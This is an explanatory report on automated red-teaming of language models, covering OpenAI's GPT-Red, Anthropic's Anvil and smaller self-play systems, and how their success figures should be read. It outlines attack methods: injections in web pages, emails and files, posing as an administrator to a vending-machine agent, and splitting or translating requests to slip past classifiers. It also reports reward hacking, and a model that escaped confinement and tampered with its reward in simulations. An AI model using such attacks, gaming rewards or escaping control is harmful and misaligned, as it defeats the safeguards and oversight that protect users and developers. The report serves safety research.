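# Using self-improving AI models to strengthen AI safety: cost-effectiveness and limits

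## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Companies that build large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, long relied mainly on human testers, who were staff, contractors, or outsiders rewarded for each weakness they reported. Researchers have tried using AI models as attackers since at least 2022, and in 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced automated attackers that they run against their own leading models. Both companies report that these attackers outdid human testers in side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI also uses the attacks to train new models to resist them.

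### Who claims what

In *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post of 15 July, OpenAI makes the broader claim that automated red-teaming is a kind of "self-improvement for safety", in which the models of one generation help to make their successors safer. The post presents GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and credits them with making GPT-5.6 its most robust model so far against one large class of attack. Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving as intended when someone gives it malicious input.

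OpenAI's case for automation is that human exercises take time to design and run, and yield too few successful attacks, of too few kinds, to train a model on. Models also now read web pages, open files and run programs for their users, so an attacker can plant instructions in more places and do more damage with them. "The risk surface grows and the blast radius also grows," Nikhil Kandpal, one of GPT-Red's creators, told MIT Technology Review in *Meet GPT-Red*.

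OpenAI expects the process to reinforce itself, and calls this a "flywheel". *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, explains the mechanism: a more robust model is a harder opponent for the next attacker to learn on, and the stronger attacker then supplies harder training material for the next model. The researchers call the flywheel a possibility in their introduction, but in their conclusion they say they believe they "have unlocked" it. The evidence fits the introduction better. OpenAI did use weaker forerunners of GPT-Red on several successive models (starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the post), and each model resisted attack better than the last. But the company also spent more computing power on each new attacker, so these results don't show whether the gains came from the flywheel or from the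 extra computing power. The researchers also acknowledge that robustness "remains far from solved".

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set itself a narrower goal, to achieve "world-class internal red-teaming" by 1 January 2027. The goal was part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that may change over time and that Anthropic intends as a "forcing function" on its own departments (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its rules forbid. The method would match or exceed the collective ability of the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they report (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic said it was moderately confident that it would succeed, and that its longer-term aim was to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers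 with large teams.

On 19 October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had compared bounties that ran from April to September with an automated system, which it presented the next month as Anvil. Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of eight test questions and three generations of safeguards, and equalled it in the other.

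Anthropic wrote this goal, ran the comparison and judged the outcome, so the announcement is the company's report on its own work. The goal named chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only the safeguards against biological ones. Comparing Anvil with the best human submission on each question is a fair test of how serious a jailbreak each side could find, because hundreds of people are then judged by their best result. It is a poorer test of how many different ways past the safeguards each side found. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press report on the November announcement, reports that samples of the two sides' attempts included 18 kinds of attack that only the people had used. A bounty participant is also probably a weak stand-in for the state-sponsored team that Anthropic has in mind.

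### In what sense this is self-improvement

Neither company claims to have a model that rewrites itself, though the phrase may suggest one. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI trained that copy to attack, collected its attacks and used them in training GPT-5.6. The improvement passes from one generation of models to the next, and people direct it at every step.

Wallace and colleagues report that people chose GPT-Red's goals, such as making a model leak simulated private data or delete a directory. They built the scenarios, mostly by converting tasks from ordinary training. They limited what GPT-Red could alter, normally to the output of a single tool or a few unprivileged files, because a real adversary might control part of a web page but not the search engine that fetched it. They also set up checks that reject any attack outside those limits. Language models perform some of these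 checks, but people wrote the rules.

Anvil depends less on special training. It runs many copies of Claude, Anthropic's own model, in parallel and relies on Claude's general ability to reason and revise its approach. Researchers can also give it starting strategies. 智东西 reports that Anthropic found Anvil usually succeeds more often when the underlying Claude model is stronger. Each new Claude model can therefore make Anvil a better attacker with little extra effort. Outsiders could try the same with any strong model they can get, but they would first have to get past its safeguards. When Anthropic left the safeguards on in the attacking model, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions.

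People may come to do less of the work. In a separate project, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the flaws in a stronger model and let it devise and test the fixes itself. With GPT-Red, OpenAI still chose the method for fixing flaws.

### Terms

A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not. In an indirect injection, the instruction is in material the model fetches, such as a web page, an email, a file or the output of a tool. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about baking bread that contains a line telling any AI model reading it to finish with a poem about turnips. The injection has worked if the summary ends with the poem. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. For example, a customer might write a message that gets a shop's chatbot to reveal a PIN it was told never to reveal. OpenAI addresses both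 types with an order of precedence among sources of text, called the instruction hierarchy, in which the system's instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and tool output comes last.

Jailbreaks also come from the user, but whereas a direct injection overrides the operator's instructions for one service, a jailbreak gets round the general ban on certain kinds of help, such as help with biological weapons. A universal jailbreak is a template that works on many forbidden requests with little change. OpenAI's evidence is mostly about prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks. Anthropic's roadmap goal covers only jailbreaks. The two companies' results therefore do not replicate each other, although both count as successes for automated red-teaming.

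The defender, or target of an attack, may be the model itself or a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and blocks harmful ones. Anthropic's newer classifier reads each answer together with the user's question, since a harmful answer can look innocent on its own. Developers can replace a classifier without changing the model it protects. To make the model itself more resistant, they use adversarial training, which means training it on attacks. The technique started in image recognition in the 2010s. For language models, it now often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model encounters an attack during a task and is rewarded if it ignores the attack and finishes the task. Requiring the model to finish the task guards against over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would be very hard to attack but useless.

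Most results in this field are attack success rates, the share of attacks that succeed, and their meaning depends on what the developer counted. A rate per scenario is the share of test situations in which at least one attack succeeded, while a rate per attempt is the share of individual tries that succeeded. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A defender that fails on 1% of attempts will therefore fail at least once against about 63% of attackers who try 100 times. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some scenarios are harder than others, but the gap between the two rates can still be very wide. OpenAI reports a rate per scenario for GPT-Red's attacks on an older model, GPT-5.1, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13%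 for human attackers. It reports a rate per attempt for GPT-5.6, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

The choice of attacks affects a measured failure rate as much as the way failures are counted. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that when it tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, fewer than 23% of them worked on GPT-5.6. That is a good result compared with over 90% for GPT-5, released a year earlier. But if the true share is close to 23%, it is hundreds of times the 0.05% figure, which is also for GPT-5.6. Either figure would be misleading if presented as the model's overall failure rate.

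A judge also has to decide whether an attack succeeded. The judge may be a program, another model or a person, and it makes mistakes. Wallace and colleagues describe a test in which the defender must not output symbols or pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program records a violation. They say their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this. For jailbreaks, a yes or no is often too crude, so both companies grade how harmful the answer was, which makes the result depend on the grading scale too.

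### How the idea developed

In 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, introduced the approach that later work followed, in which one model writes test questions and another answers them. Other researchers used automated search to find strings of characters that would break a model's refusals. This often required access to the model's inner workings, and the strings did not work well on other models. Later work repeated the model-against-model tests and fixed the defender between rounds. MART did this in 2023, and *Self-Evolving Adversarial Safety Optimization for Large Language Models* (SEAS, 2024) claimed a level of safety comparable to GPT-4's after three rounds. The SEAS researchers thought that attackers with a single fixed strategy would become less effective as models improved, which is a reason to let the attacker change as well. In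 2025, Mickel Liu and colleagues replaced the separate rounds with online self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other at the same time. GPT-Red belongs to this line of work. Wallace and colleagues name the self-play work among the closest to their own, and say that their advance on it is in scale, with far more scenarios and defenders.

### Four parts of the claim

"Today's models can make tomorrow's safer" is really four claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

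First, the automated attacker has to find important weaknesses. A high success rate does not establish that it does, as the Chinese reply shows. A weakness is important if a real adversary could reach it and do harm with it, and the attacker is worth having if people would have missed the weakness or found it too late. Time matters a good deal because, as Anthropic points out, its own testers have hours or days with a model before release, while attackers can spend weeks or months on it once it is on sale.

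Training on the attacks also has to help. Comparing an old model with a new one gives only weak evidence of this, because the two differ in many ways besides the attacks in their training. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injection than its best model had four months earlier. GPT-Red may well have caused this drop, but a cleaner test is to train the same model with and without the attacks and check both versions for over-refusal.

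The gain also has to hold against other attackers. A defender trained on one attacker's output may have learned little beyond that attacker's habits. Wallace and colleagues see this as the flaw in earlier adversarial training. Models fitted themselves to the patterns in a small set of attacks and stayed open to adaptive attacks, which an adversary revises in response to the defence. So the 0.05% is weaker evidence of real-world safety than a higher figure would be if the defender had faced attackers it had not trained against and who had time to adapt. This is probably the hardest of the four to show, since no developer can test against every future attacker.

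Even a real and lasting gain might not be worth its cost. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The same money could have gone to human testers, monitoring, or limits on what a model may do without permission. A fair comparison would weigh the harm each option prevents against its price, but attack success rates do not measure harm. The options can also be combined. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI keeps its human testers and gives some of their finds to GPT-Red, which then searches for variations. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that the results look very promising and that human expertise will still matter. She would like to know where human testing is needed most.

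## Training an attacker by self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play against a group of defenders, and Wallace and colleagues describe a full round of this training in detail.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a scenario made up of a conversation, a set of files and one defender from the pool. In the full training run, the pool included OpenAI's earlier models, up to GPT-5.5.

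The training program then sets where the attack may go and what it must achieve. Under GPT-Red's threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker can see and do, GPT-Red can attack through one slot. The slot may be the text of a single web page, the body of an email, a calendar entry, the output of a developer's function or a few source files in a coding task. Files that hold the user's standing instructions to the agent are off limits. In some scenarios the attack has to be an image, which GPT-Red makes with OpenAI's image generator. If the image replaces a document that the defender needs, it must keep the original facts and figures so that the user's task can still be completed. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the slot. It also receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send an access key to an outside address.

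GPT-Red then drafts an attack and tests it. It has a terminal for writing files and running programs, and a tool that runs the defender on a draft and reports what happened. GPT-Red reads the report, edits the draft and tries again, within a limited number of queries. It also learned to write short programs that test many variants at once. The researchers call this black-box access because GPT-Red cannot look inside the defender, but the tool sometimes returns the defender's full sequence of actions, and often the probabilities it assigned to its words. An outsider attacking a commercial product would rarely see that much, so success rates in this setup probably overstate what the same attacker could do from outside.

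The system discards the drafts and keeps only the final version. An attack that breaks the limits, for instance by being too long or not matching the normal format of the tool's output, earns zero. The system puts a valid attack into the slot, and the defender resumes its task from that point.

The scoring depends on the type of attack. For indirect prompt injections, GPT-Red gets a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender gets one if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the instruction but fails the task, both models can end up without a reward. For direct injections, a program usually checks whether the defender broke a higher-ranking instruction, and one model's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red is trained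 to raise that score, and the defender to lower it by refusing or giving a safe version of the answer.

Reinforcement learning then makes both models more likely to repeat the choices that earned reward, so each faces a slightly different opponent in the next round. OpenAI also included ordinary tasks in GPT-Red's training to preserve general abilities, such as following instructions, and to keep the model honest.

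### The worst case, and how close an attacker gets to it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked on image classifiers and framed adversarial training as a search for the model that does best under the worst attack:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, *y* is the correct answer, and *θ* is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An adversary changes the input by *δ*, and *S* is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The loss *L* is high when the model gets the answer wrong, and E averages over the data. In the inner part of the formula, the maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change that does the most damage to the current model. In the outer part, the developer chooses parameters that keep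 this damage as small as possible on average. For GPT-Red, *S* is roughly everything that it could validly write in its slot, and the loss is high when the defender obeys the attack.

A perfect solution would guarantee that no attack within the threat model works, because if the worst allowed change causes little loss, so does every other allowed change. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and a trained attacker only approximates it. Suppose that the best attack GPT-Red finds causes a loss *A*, and the worst attack that exists causes a loss *M*. *M* is at least as large as *A*, and training on GPT-Red's attacks lowers *A*. The gap *M* − *A* remains unknown, because measuring it would require finding the worst attack. When attacks stop succeeding, the defender may have become robust, or the attacker may be failing to find the attacks that still work, and we can't tell which from the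 attack success rate alone.

In the image experiments this gap could be very large. Mądry and colleagues trained some networks on a low-compute attack that changes the picture in a single step. When the threat model allowed large changes, those networks overfitted to the narrow set of attacks they had seen and had no robustness to an attack that took many smaller steps. Networks trained on the many-step attack did far better, but their accuracy still depended on the strength of the attack. The digit classifier got 93.2% of pictures right against a 40-step attack from one random starting point, and 89.3% against a 100-step attack from 20 starting points. On a harder collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered pictures and 45.8% under the strongest attack tested.

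The researchers had some evidence that little of the gap remained for attacks of this type. They ran the attack on the same picture from 100,000 random starting points and found many different attacks that all did about the same damage, though they could not rule out a rare attack that was much worse. There is less reason for confidence with text, because an image attacker can calculate which small change to each pixel will raise the loss, whereas GPT-Red has to write something, test it and rewrite it.

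Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the gap for text is considerable, at least for an inexperienced attacker. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) hardened GPT-5-Mini against direct injections, froze it, and trained an attacker against it. Few attacks succeeded at first, but the success rate rose gradually throughout training. Because the defender did not change, part of its early resistance must have been due to the attacker's lack of skill.

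A weak defender can also fail to learn if the attacker is too strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the many-step attack, the networks stopped learning anything useful and put every picture in the same class. A language model that refuses every request has failed in much the same way, because it gives the same response to every input.

### What makes the attacker stronger

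Nobody can compute the worst attack on a language model, so OpenAI's design work aimed to approximate it. To study how best to use a limited number of queries, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of attacking a set of direct-injection tasks. The attacker either tried each task *N* times independently or made *N* queries in sequence, where it could learn from each result. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker broke the defender in more scenarios, and its advantage was clearest when it had many queries. The attacker was a frozen model without refusal training, not GPT-Red, so the result supports the query tool but doesn't show what training adds to it. In a separate comparison on indirect injections, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries, and also tended to make more of them.

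Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a frozen attacker with a query tool. Although the attacker was frozen, its attacks became harder over time because it tested its drafts on a defender that kept improving. To test whether training the attacker as well is worthwhile, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model separately against three attackers: a frozen one, a frozen one with the query tool, and one that learned through self-play. The model that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out tests of direct injection and ended up the most robust of the three.

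During self-play, the attacker's success rate against a given defender rose each time the attacker discovered a new strategy, then fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with crude demands to ignore earlier instructions and, late in training, used elaborate attacks that imitated the defender's own reasoning.

Waves of this kind do not prove progress, since two players can keep adapting to each other without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check for progress, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models throughout a run and tested attackers against defenders from different points in it. With few exceptions, later attackers beat every saved defender, old or new, more often than earlier attackers did. The attacker evidently kept its old skills as it gained new ones, at least on the one type of direct-injection task tested.

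Training an attacker against a fixed defender worked less well. According to Wallace and colleagues, such attackers became good at beating that defender but did worse against unfamiliar ones. They were also more prone to mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to one kind of attack. OpenAI published no figures for this, but Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured it in much smaller models in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). They used GPT-4o to sort attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and kept returning to subjects such as disinformation campaigns even when given quite different requests to work from. After self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

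Self-play alone did not prevent mode collapse at OpenAI. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though both sides were learning. Liu and colleagues also used only one defender, but their result was different. The length of training may explain the difference, since one of the small runs took about three and a half hours and OpenAI's used vastly more computing power, but neither team tested this.

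To counter mode collapse, OpenAI added defenders that were robust to different types of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them. In one early run, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers then took the attacks that had beaten one defender and replayed them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which is good evidence that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. The result is weaker evidence that a varied pool cures mode collapse, because the researchers do not report the same test for an attacker trained on a single defender. Tailored attacks may also be less useful for training a future model, which may not share the quirks they exploit.

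### Smaller versions outside OpenAI

Other researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's run, but they can repeat two self-play systems that separate teams published in 2025. Liu and colleagues built one of them, Self-RedTeam, and used it to train five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The same model rewrites a request as the attacker and then answers the rewritten version as the defender. It reasons before each move, but the opposing role does not see the reasoning. Half of the 26,000 starting requests are harmful, and the other half are harmless but resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so the defender gains nothing by refusing everything.

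The outcome rewards in Self-RedTeam are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. This allowed the researchers to prove a safety theorem, which assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and that training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. If some prompt led to a harmful answer with a score below zero, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing. No such prompt can exist at equilibrium, so the defender is safe against every prompt. However, an attacker at equilibrium is the worst-case attacker of Mądry's formula, so the theorem assumes that training has closed the gap between the trained attacker and the worst-case one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The theorem also defines safety by the scores of the model that assigns the rewards.

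In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, self-play halved the share of adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection that led to harmful answers, from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model still complied with 96.9% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 99.2% before. A separate automated attacker that works over several turns of conversation succeeded in 66% of cases, down from 76%.

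Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to two features of this design. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender, so their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also reject zero-sum rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless and complies, or treats a harmless one as harmful and refuses. The judge picks the better of two answers, because the researchers found that models do this more reliably than they assign scores.

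Paulus and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen2.5-7B on fixed sets of attack prompts. Each figure is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, judge assigns scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, judge compares pairs, attacker does not learn | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
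| AdvGame, judge compares pairs, attacker learns | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam here, but the form of the game explains only part of the difference. The variant in which the judge assigns scores already has separate models and rewards that are not zero-sum, and on HarmBench it was barely ahead of Self-RedTeam. Most of the remaining improvement came with the variant that compares pairs, which also uses a different training algorithm. Even that variant depended heavily on generating practice material from a running average of recent versions of the models. When the researchers used only the latest versions, the WildJailbreak figure rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Training the attacker roughly halved the WildJailbreak figure but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

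The gains also came with more over-refusal, though the increase varied by model. Compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking prompts fell from 100% to 94.4% for Qwen, and from 98.8% to 69.9% for Llama 3.1-8B in a parallel experiment. Self-RedTeam scored 72.8% on the same Llama test when Paulus and colleagues trained it with the published code. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own version, so small differences in training or grading evidently have a large effect on the score.

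GPT-Red resembles AdvGame more than Self-RedTeam because it is a separate model from its defenders and its rewards are often asymmetric. AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, both small systems, independently support the general method, especially training the attacker. But they deal with harmful requests in conversation and don't involve agents that read web pages or run programs, so they provide little evidence about prompt injection.

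### When the reward is wrong

Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns reward more common, whether or not the developers meant to reward it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits a gap between what is rewarded and what the developers intended. In self-play, a faulty reward can teach both models the wrong behaviour. The attacker learns to produce worthless attacks, and the defender loses reward when it behaves acceptably, so it may learn to avoid acceptable behaviour.

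OpenAI's attackers regularly exploited such faults. One example is the request for a reply in Chinese, which a checking program counted as a use of forbidden symbols. In another, the defender had to produce correctly formatted data, and the attacker asked for so many nested levels that the defender was likely to lose count of the brackets. That mistake comes from poor counting, so more practice in deciding whose instructions to obey would not prevent it.

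Guo and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by choosing tasks that should stay easy whatever the attacker wrote. They graded answers with a short program, which they finalized before any attack, tested on sample answers and reviewed by hand. They left out jailbreaks because a simple program cannot judge them. They also warned that if attacker and defender trained together without such checkable rewards, the two models' goals might drift away from robustness.

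GPT-Red's training includes jailbreaks, which are graded by a rubric rather than a program, so OpenAI added two filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change such as a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation. It probably removes a good deal of nonsense, but real adversaries can send implausible text, so GPT-Red may get less practice with strange-looking attacks that work. Wallace and colleagues consider their checks on the threat model highly effective, based on qualitative inspection, but they give no error rate.

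The smaller systems had the same problem. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone, the share of its rewritten requests that kept their original intent dropped to roughly 60%, so it was winning partly by changing the question. Self-RedTeam therefore gives the attacker an extra reward for preserving the intent, and AdvGame never lets an unfaithful rewrite win against a faithful one. Paulus and colleagues also found that training scores can mislead. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs, the rewards during training looked better, but harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. The two reward curves came from different judges and are not strictly comparable, but a developer who watched only the curves would have picked the worse model.

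These are small research systems, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) suggests that keeping rewards in order is also difficult at scale. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the exercises on which its models practise, for about a month. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and it reinstated those only after repair. The figure covers Anthropic's general training, not self-play between attackers and defenders, and Anthropic doesn't give the share that involved reward hacking. Still, OpenAI makes most of GPT-Red's scenarios from ordinary training tasks, and any faults in those tasks could carry over.

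Finding the faults takes judgement as well as monitoring. Anthropic reports that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed exercises stayed in use longer. In February it discarded three days of one model's training, partly because the model was earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats to its answers.

A model that learns to cheat from a faulty reward can also misbehave outside the training task. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model then broke out of its confinement, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. GPT-Red is designed to attack, so a general willingness to cheat might be harder to notice in it than in an ordinary assistant.

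In a later follow-up, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. If that is also true of attackers, it complicates OpenAI's hope for a flywheel, because a stronger GPT-Red would be better at finding both real weaknesses in the defender and flaws in how its own attacks are scored.

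## What automated attackers find and what they miss

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-Red outperforms people is the test on GPT-5.1, where GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. The scenarios came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Wallace and colleagues removed the human-written attacks from these scenarios and had GPT-Red write its own. The real gap may be smaller than these figures suggest, depending on the rules each side worked under and what OpenAI counted.

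### GPT-Red against human attackers

In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times over three weeks, and 8,648 attacks succeeded. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a job, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The participant had to make it take a specified harmful action by writing text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control. In one scenario, the participant wrote the body of a marketing email, which had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

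The participants saw the whole conversation so far, the exact action required and the tools the agent had used. They could also try an attack, read the agent's reply and revise the attack before asking for a verdict. Few real attackers know this much. GPT-Red's query tool can reveal still more, including judge models' verdicts on each draft, but Wallace and colleagues don't say how much it revealed in this test.

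People had less opportunity to study GPT-5.1 in particular. Gray Swan added it only for the last wave of the competition and hid the names of all the models, so nobody could knowingly draw on past experience with it. The prizes totaled $40,000, or about $86 per participant. GPT-Red, by contrast, had trained extensively on OpenAI's models, including close relatives of GPT-5.1, though apparently not GPT-5.1 itself.

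In most scenarios, the people also had to keep the attack hidden, because it counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. With robust models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also met this second condition. Wallace and colleagues don't mention such a rule for GPT-Red. If its attacks only had to trigger the action, that alone could account for a good part of the gap. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a separate competition with unequal standards, in which people had to get an agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks had to achieve only the attacker's.

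It is also unclear what the 13% measures. Most likely it is the average success rate of single human attacks, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write one attack without testing it. It can't be the success rate per attempt in the competition, because that was only 8.5% for the weakest of the 13 models. It also doesn't seem to be the share of scenarios in which somebody beat GPT-5.1. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in fewer scenarios than any other model, but still in 13 of 37 (35%), so as a group they must have beaten GPT-5.1 in at least that share. If the 13% is the average for single attacks, OpenAI compared one try by a person with the result of many tries by GPT-Red. Counting every scenario in which any participant succeeded, the human figure to compare with GPT-Red's 84% would be above a third, provided OpenAI used the same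 scenarios.

GPT-5.5 did much better once it could test its drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did even better. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from repeated testing, and the rest from its training.

An average over 464 people is also a poor measure of the best of them. Dziemian and colleagues looked for families of nearly identical attacks that worked across many scenarios and models. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which presented the conversation to the agent as a simulation. It succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A developer deciding whether it still needs human testers would want to know how GPT-Red compares with that participant.

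Wallace and colleagues caution in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that GPT-Red is far better than a typical participant at attacking a prepared scenario. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition five times between January and August 2026, so OpenAI could make a fairer comparison by entering GPT-Red alongside people, on new scenarios and under the same rules.

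### Attacks on working agents

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent from the testing company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers over Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: get Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. After testing many messages in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three on the real system by posing as a trusted administrator.

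This is better evidence of practical skill than the competition, because GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the model and software behind Vendy, and an attack that worked in simulation also worked on the live system. But it is a single case, and most outsiders would have no simulation to practise on. A person might well have thought of the same attack, since posing as someone in authority is one of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in the human attacks. GPT-Red's advantage may be persistence more than originality. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that it is very good at finding exactly what will work, compared with a human tester.

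In another test, GPT-Red attacked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red had to make the agent leak data in ten tasks that were kept out of its training. It could choose the order of the tasks and apply lessons from one to the next. Wallace and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 as the attacker in the same setup, and repeated the experiment three times for each model. The two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to succeed.

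Both attackers had the same tools, so this comparison is the clearest evidence that training made GPT-Red a better attacker. It also suggests that specialised training helps most against difficult targets. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison covered only ten tasks and one small defender. OpenAI reports no human result on these tasks.

### A general model as the attacker

Anthropic got strong results without training a special attacker. According to 智东西, Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic system, the Investigator Agent. Anvil's parallel Claude sessions can start from strategies that researchers suggest, such as spreading a request over several messages or asking in a foreign language. In the cybersecurity tests, the sessions mainly split forbidden tasks into parts that looked harmless and reworded or translated requests until they passed the classifier. Over 84%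 of sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find the boundary between what the classifier allowed and what it blocked.

Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous best automated attacker completed 75 on a similar budget. The older attacker could go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, but it had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies. Anvil's better tools probably explain much of the improvement, though a stronger Claude model would also have helped, if Anthropic used one for Anvil.

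Access to classifier scores helps attackers considerably. Someone attacking a commercial product normally learns only whether the classifier blocked a request, but a score also shows whether a rewording came closer to passing. Anthropic found that government testers could refine their attacks when it gave them direct access to such scores. If the participants in its bug bounty worked without scores, part of Anvil's lead over people came from having them.

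In biology, Anvil won 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so its lead extended beyond its single best result on each question. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that Anvil needed no more than 48 hours. In one round of the bounty, people found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, and weaker ones for three more. Anthropic also compared three of Anvil's universal jailbreaks with the two best that people had submitted in the latest round, and Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

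The cybersecurity comparison tested six tasks on each of four versions of Anthropic's protected models, for 24 combinations in total. The attacker had to get the protected model to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment, performing every step itself. Outside expert teams tried 22 combinations and reported success in 11. Anthropic examined the records and disallowed nine of these because the experts had used a second model, with weak safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anvil succeeded under the same rules in all 24 combinations.

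The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, because they may have worked as intended if another model did the dangerous part. But a criminal could combine models just as the experts did, so the nine disallowed attacks are still useful evidence about real risk. The experts' score on Anthropic's task, two valid successes in 22, is therefore a poor measure of what they could have accomplished with the tools available to them.

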